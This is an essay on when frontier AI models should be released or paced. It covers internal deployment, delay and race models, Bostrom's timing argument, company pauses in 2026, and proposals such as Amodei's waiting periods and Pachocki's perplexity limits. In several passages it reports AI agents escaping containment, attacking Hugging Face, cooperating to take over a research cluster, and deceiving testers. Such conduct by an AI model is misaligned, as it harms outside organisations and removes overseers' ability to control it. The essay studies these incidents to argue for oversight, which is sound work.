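The employees who doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic can safely release their strongest models disagree about what to do instead. Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026 cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Some employees think researchers will find a way to control the models. Others want the companies to stop training new ones. A third group would keep future frontier models for internal use.

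People who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show how common these views are. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the problem exists. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Exame points out that neither company has announced a general halt, and that the GPT-6.2 models released in November are not the ones under debate.

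Whether it makes sense to limit a model to internal use depends on why it is unsafe to release. If the danger is that criminals would use it, keeping it inside the company stops most of them. But Mills's sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One researcher expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Restricting such a model to employees doesn't make it safe, and employees would probably give it more access than most customers could.

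Anthropic made the same point when it replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work.

### Power and knowledge in few hands

Suppose a company solves all of these problems and has a strong internal model that works as intended and has never leaked. The company can then find flaws in other people's software, do research faster than its rivals and plan with better advice than any government has. People outside the company may not know the model exists.

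*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes two dangers of internal deployment. A company could automate its own AI research until progress is too fast for anyone to oversee. It could also gain enough power, unseen by outsiders, to threaten democratic institutions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, adds that people who want to seize power normally need help from many others, who can refuse. A small group with exclusive access to very capable AI might not need their help.

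A withheld model can also help to build its successor. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that Claude led 26 per cent of this work at Anthropic, by the company's own measure. If only developers can use their best models, and those models speed up development, the gap between those developers and everyone else may keep growing.

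None of this is evidence that a company is planning to abuse its models. Companies answer to owners, customers and courts, and employees who object can speak up, as Mills's sources did. But some of those sources told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and secrecy makes it harder for staff to act as a check. According to The Information's account of the limits on cryptography research, OpenAI moved that work to a "need to know" basis, which makes a leak less likely but also leaves fewer people who could object.

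Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, decide in advance who may use a model and for what, and share key information with governments. Some of this has begun under California's disclosure law and OpenAI's rules for models that reach its Critical threshold.

Outsiders still mostly see what a company chooses to show them. In the July case, OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and those dates excluded the earlier incidents in training. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This access would be most useful for models that the public never sees, because no customer can report their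 faults.

Politicians have asked for less formal kinds of access. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying that the American people "deserve to hear directly from these employees".

### Benefits without the model

A company can share some of a model's benefits without releasing the model. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes one option from the debate, selling products for work, science and other fields without giving customers the model's full power. For example, a laboratory could send in a protein and get back a list of promising drug candidates, but it couldn't ask the model anything else.

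A company can also publish results from a model it keeps internal. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof. Other mathematicians can now use the result without having access to the model or trusting it.

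Mathematical results are unusually easy to check, because a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. A drug candidate needs years of trials, and a large program might contain a flaw that no reviewer finds. If the model that wrote the program hides its reasoning, the company selling it may not know about the flaw either. Limited products are therefore safest where customers can easily check the output, or where a mistake does little damage.

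Limited products also leave the developer to decide which problems the model works on. A drug company might get its product long before a charity that studies a rare disease. This arrangement is still much better for the public than withholding the model completely, and a regulator could require fair terms of access. But the developer has to keep running the model to supply the products, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry risks too. Limited products work well against misuse and partly address concentrated power, but they don't help with a model that its own developer can't contain.

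### The laboratory as the first stage

The first stage of a release is inside the laboratory, where a model can already harm outsiders. In some ways this stage is riskier than a trial with customers. The model may not have finished its alignment training, testers may have switched off safeguards to measure its full ability, and it runs close to the company's code and weights. The laboratory stage can also be large. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, whereas Anthropic's Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations.

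A developer could start internal tests with fewer agents. If one agent in 1,000 would try to break out, a batch of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. A batch of 30,000 would include about 30, and they might help each other, as the agents did in July. As in a release to customers, the developer would have to increase the number of agents in steps, and it should review the transcripts at each step. Before the first step, it should turn on the monitors, check that the tasks are possible and give agents a way to report that they are stuck. If testers need to turn off the model's own safeguards, the isolation has to be correspondingly stronger.

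OpenAI's safety review before internal use protects outsiders only if the company considers the risks to them, since they have no part in the decision. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test, and it couldn't warn the company responsible because it didn't know which company that was.

In such cases, it would help to have a rule that every frontier developer immediately searches its own records when an organisation reports an attack by an unknown AI agent. Hugging Face published its report on 16 July. If OpenAI had searched its records that day, it might have stopped its agents three days before they took over its research cluster.

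## Safety against speed of release

A developer that delays releasing a system may make it safer, but people go without it in the meantime. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, helps show how long the developer should wait.

Each month of delay costs B. Release causes harm H with a probability that starts at p₀ and falls at a rate k per month as the developer works on safety. After a delay of t months, the total expected cost is

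B t + H p₀ e^(−kt)

Waiting another month makes sense as long as it removes more expected harm than it costs. The two are equal when

t = ln(k H p₀ / B) / k

If B is 1, H is 1,000, p₀ is 5 per cent and k is 0.2, the risk falls by about 18 per cent a month and the best delay is about 11.5 months. Immediate release has an expected cost of 50. After 11.5 months, the risk has fallen to 0.5 per cent and the total cost is 16.5. Waiting two years would raise the total cost to 24.4, because little risk is left to remove in the second year.

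The best delay depends heavily on H, which nobody knows well. If H is 100, the developer should release at once, and if it is 10,000, it should wait 23 months. The best delay also depends on k, rising and then falling as k decreases. If k is 1, safety work removes most of the risk in two months and the best delay is about four months. If k is 0.05, the best delay is 18 months. If k is 0.02, there should be no delay at all, because the harm that a month of waiting prevents is no greater than the loss it causes.

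### Useless waiting and impatient rivals

The model assumes that the system becomes safer while its release is delayed. The strongest argument for iterative deployment is that developers learn about safety only from use. If that is true, the risk stays at 5 per cent during the delay, and each month adds 1 to the total loss. The developer should then release the system immediately if its benefits are worth an expected harm of 50, and otherwise never release it. A small first release is better than either option, but only for harms that grow with the number of users.

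If k is again 0.2 and a rival releases an equally risky system in month 4, the developer's best choice depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is criminal use, criminals can use the rival's system instead, so the expected harm is 50 whatever the developer does. A long delay then loses 1 a month and prevents no harm, though defenders may get some use out of the first four months. If the danger is that each system might break out on its own, the rival's release adds a separate risk. Waiting still reduces the developer's own share of the risk, and the best delay is still about 11 months. The argument that someone else will release it anyway is therefore much stronger for misuse than for misaligned conduct.

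A rival also changes B differently for the company and the public. Customers who can buy the rival's system lose little from the delay, so the public's B might fall to 0.2, which would make its best delay almost 20 months. The company is losing those customers, so its B might rise to 3, which would cut its best delay to 6 months even if it counted all the harm to strangers as its own.

### Economic models of adoption

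In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly different industries should adopt a technology that is more productive than the old one but may turn out to be dangerous. They assume that society learns about the danger over time and that firms can't always go back to the old technology after a disaster. Under these assumptions, the best path is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later.

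Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous and that, if it is, the danger has a 10 per cent chance of showing each month. After a year without trouble, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 6.6 per cent, which justifies wider use.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more productive technology then does more harm if people adopt it before they know it is safe. They also find that firms that don't bear all the damage adopt the technology inefficiently, and that applying one rule to every industry helps but is generally not enough.

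*How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), by another economist, Joshua Gans, assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real use. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger when adoption is reversible. In the example, if only a hundredth as many people use the technology and the monthly chance of discovery falls to 0.1 per cent, a year without trouble lowers the chance of danger only from 20 to 19.8 per cent.

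Both assumptions fit some real cases. Only wide use revealed how much GPT-4o flattered people, and OpenAI reversed the update within days, which is the situation Gans describes. But once a dangerous model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. OpenAI also learned from the July breach without releasing the research model that caused most of the damage, so laboratory use can teach a developer a lot, though it can also harm outsiders.

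### A model of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model competition between teams developing AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has some ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

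When two teams know each other's ability, the leader sets its safety level no higher than its lead divided by e, because above that level the other team would rather lower its own safety and overtake. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is 0.5, the chance is 60 per cent. If e is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

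Adding more teams can also increase the danger, and so can giving teams more information. Teams that know how close the race is take more risks than teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own. The model assumes that one winner gets everything and that safety always slows development. Neither assumption is quite true of today's companies, which sell competing products at the same time and lose customers when an unreliable agent deletes files.

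### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom has since returned to the question. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

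(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

When Bostrom adds safety progress to his model, the best delay is usually a few years at most. As in the small model, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Valuing the near future more than the distant future lengthens the best delay, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now.

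He also separates the time before a superintelligence exists from the time between building and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the finished system, because they can then study it directly. The best plan in many of his scenarios is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it. If tests during the pause reveal something about the risk, the developer should not fix a launch date in advance, but launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't.

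The 97 per cent figure is the weakest part of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a guide to policy, because it leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom says this is deliberate. He cites his own earlier result that very long delays could be best if future generations count, and he appears to have written, in a discussion of the paper, that he wouldn't argue that the narrower view is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still calls the paper a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

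An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that even humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors should accept more. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk, since a selfish developer might respond to a safer method by launching earlier.

Bostrom's argument for a late pause seems more useful than his argument for speed. It depends on safety research being more productive when researchers have the real system, not on anyone living for 1,400 years. It also depends on the system being safe to keep in a laboratory while they study it, and the breaches of 2026 make that doubtful.

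### The case for speed

Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day. If future models would eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, and each day's delay in the models delays the cures by a day, a six-week delay would lose about 71,000 lives. That is a very large loss, but it is about 1 in 100,000 of the world's population, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by that much. If the models would end nearly all deaths, the delay would have to cut that chance by about 1 in 1,000.

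Delaying a model by a day probably delays a cure by less than a day, because new drugs have to go through trials that no model can skip. People can also keep using existing models while the development of new ones slows, and Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that they are nowhere near making the most of those. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead to policies that ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. In June, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, which came close to such a ban for some customers, though the block lasted only a few months.

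The best argument for speed in cybersecurity is that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. A company without access to such a model has similar flaws and doesn't know where they are. This supports early access for defenders more than early access for everyone.

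In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should put resilience ahead of attempts to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Such restrictions are hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies, and leave everyone exposed if one safeguard fails. A resilient society has many separate defences near where the harm would happen. Email filters, for instance, catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because organisations take years to change how they work, so there should be time to build such defences.

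The July breach partly supports them. Hugging Face's own defences caught the attack, while OpenAI, which had built the agents, hadn't noticed it. But resilience takes time and money too, and Hugging Face had the advantage of being a technology company with skilled staff. Resilience works least well where defence is much slower than attack. An email provider can update its filters overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. It therefore remains important to keep a model's knowledge of biological weapons away from attackers, and delaying release gives the slower defences time to catch up.

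### What caution cost in 2026

OpenAI has paused training more than once. Rodriguez says that in August it halted its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests of Astra, a decision she calls expensive and admirable. She adds that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the 11-day pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has not published a figure for this cost. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman as saying that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects while the engineers worked on security.

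Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would not begin pretraining its next model until January at the earliest, at least six weeks later than the November date it had planned. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, and it said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller research projects are continuing, and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

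Anthropic held back finished models too. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a six-week delay that stopped all progress would lose as much improvement as a three-month delay would have a year earlier. The actual loss is smaller because research continues, and some critics doubt the estimate. Hyperdimensional notes that Anthropic redacted much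 of METR's data and that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. According to the newsletter, the company had already told investors in October, in its prospectus, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. That disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but it also makes the announcement less of a new sacrifice.

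Caution hasn't visibly hurt either company's sales so far. Both released new flagship models in November. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though an index added the stock that day, which required funds to buy it.

### How much time one company can buy

According to WPXI, Amodei described six weeks as substantial because the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese models. These are his own estimates, and he has an interest in making the delay look like a serious disadvantage. The blogger thezvi thinks the lead over China is larger.

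These leads limit how much a delay can reduce risk. In the small model, six weeks of safety work removes about 24 per cent of the risk, three months about 45 per cent and nine months about 83 per cent. A company with a three-month lead can do up to three months of this work before a rival has a comparable AI model. It can't do nine months alone, but American companies could if they all slowed down and kept a nine-month lead over China.

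OpenAI expects an open model of similar ability soon. If one is released, a delay would no longer help prevent misuse, but it would still reduce the risk from the company's own agents.

The lag can change, though. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists Amodei's proposals for widening it: restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and steps to stop developers from training a competing model on another model's output. If these measures work, Americans can go slower without losing their lead. The measures may also make China less willing to agree to slow down.

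### Amodei's two essays

Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) argues for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the July breach convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could be catastrophic. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

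He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers can study the real problem. In terms of the small model, he thinks k was near zero then and is high now. He believes an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk.

His September plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
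- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to on its own. The agreement between companies would require an exemption from US antitrust law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). For the international step, Amodei suggested a speed limit on self-improving AI and compared it with the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles.

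*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation instead of a pause, which Amodei still considers "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and authorities could block training or internal use as well as release. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and obeying it would not protect a careless company from lawsuits.

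Two of his principles would slow development directly. The first is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts work on safety and security.

Suppose that building the next model takes 120 days with the current model's help, and that a new model doubles the pace. The work then takes 60 days with no waiting period, 67 days with a 14-day one, 90 days with a 60-day one, and 105 days with a 90-day one. The added delay is shorter than the waiting period because the old model can keep helping during the wait. If a future model multiplied the pace by 100, the work would take little more than a day without a waiting period and just over 60 days with a 60-day one. The rule adds little delay at today's pace, but it would slow the work considerably if AI research sped up enormously,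 which is when people would most need time to examine each model.

The other principle is to block training or deployment when a model reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, but Johnson reports that Amodei prefers blocking because it rewards companies for making safer technology. Improving its monitors could help a company unblock a training run, but would not raise a limit on its computing power. Blocking works only if someone can measure capability in a way that companies can't easily evade.

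### A limit tied to perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, has proposed such a measure. Perplexity is based on the prediction penalty used in pretraining. Log-perplexity is the average of this penalty over text the model has not seen, and a lower value means better prediction.

Pachocki published values measured on OpenAI's internal code. The third column, calculated assuming natural logarithms, gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

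| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | New abilities that nobody can name yet |

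He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will pass until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. He worries that AI could soon, possibly as early as 2027, produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining, as it has in mathematics. Progress in alignment would probably not keep up.

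The measure has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also reflects better algorithms. It has several weaknesses, most of which Pachocki acknowledges.

Perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. thezvi notes that OpenAI's perplexity values barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable by learning to reason. A company could stop at the agreed perplexity limit and keep making its models more dangerous through reinforcement learning. Pachocki suggests using perplexity alongside other measurements, which would have to capture these improvements.

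Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a text of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total penalty of 200. If one company splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the penalty by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens solves this, and Microsoft has suggested doing so. For now, Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text, split into the same tokens. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Microsoft's pretraining seems to be some months behind OpenAI's.

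Some of any text is unpredictable, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If it is 0.3, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13 per cent of the avoidable error. If it is 0.6, the same step removes 38 per cent. A limit of 0.70 could therefore permit a small advance or a very large one. Past values can't settle this, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

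Publishing scores could make a race more dangerous if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that teams take more risks when they know how close they are to their rivals. The scores are most useful if companies agree on a limit at the same time. Altman and Brockman support the idea, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

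### Should companies police themselves?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry shouldn't design its own oversight. In his view, bank supervision works because the state sends the supervisors and can impose heavy fines, whereas a company can dismiss evaluators it invited. He also expects many evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they assess, which pay beginners around $400,000. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

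Amodei's second essay calls for mandatory testing and says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. No such law exists yet, and thezvi doubts that it would have enough force. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for itself. Amodei wants the law to set the limits, whereas OpenAI proposes that developers agree on them among themselves.

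Others doubt that the companies mean it. In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it "cost-free" rhetoric from a company preparing to sell shares, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. According to a line thezvi quotes from the prospectus, the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The delay announced in November is some evidence against Marcus, but the delay is small and Anthropic can end it at any time.

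### Is pacing enough?

Texas congressman Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to impose one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If a superintelligence can't be controlled, as Yampolskiy argues, pacing only postpones the disaster. In the small model, k is then zero for the most capable systems, H is enormous and the right delay is permanent.

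A ban would need the same tests and measurements as pacing, because someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful to control, though it would be simpler to explain than a series of thresholds. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI can't be built safely. He hasn't said what evidence would convince him, which makes that promise hard to rely on.

### Will rivals and governments join?

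Infobae's main criticism of the September essay was that Anthropic promised to let others watch it but did not promise to slow down alone. The company has since slowed down alone for six weeks. A longer slowdown still depends on others because, in the race model, each company may prefer that everyone slow down and still lose by slowing down first.

There are some signs of cooperation. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to make pacing possible, and that OpenAI and Anthropic backed it through their official accounts. Microsoft has published a perplexity score, but Anthropic hasn't, and thezvi thinks securities law may make publishing one difficult until 14 December, when the restrictions that follow Anthropic's share sale end.

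Governments have done less. The White House and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't slow anyone down. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has named AI regulation as a top priority for his party's new majority. A law would bind American companies, including those that never signed anything, but not Chinese ones. An agreement with China would need a form of checking that neither country has yet accepted. A perplexity score wouldn't be enough, because each developer measures its own models on its own computers and could leave the best one out.
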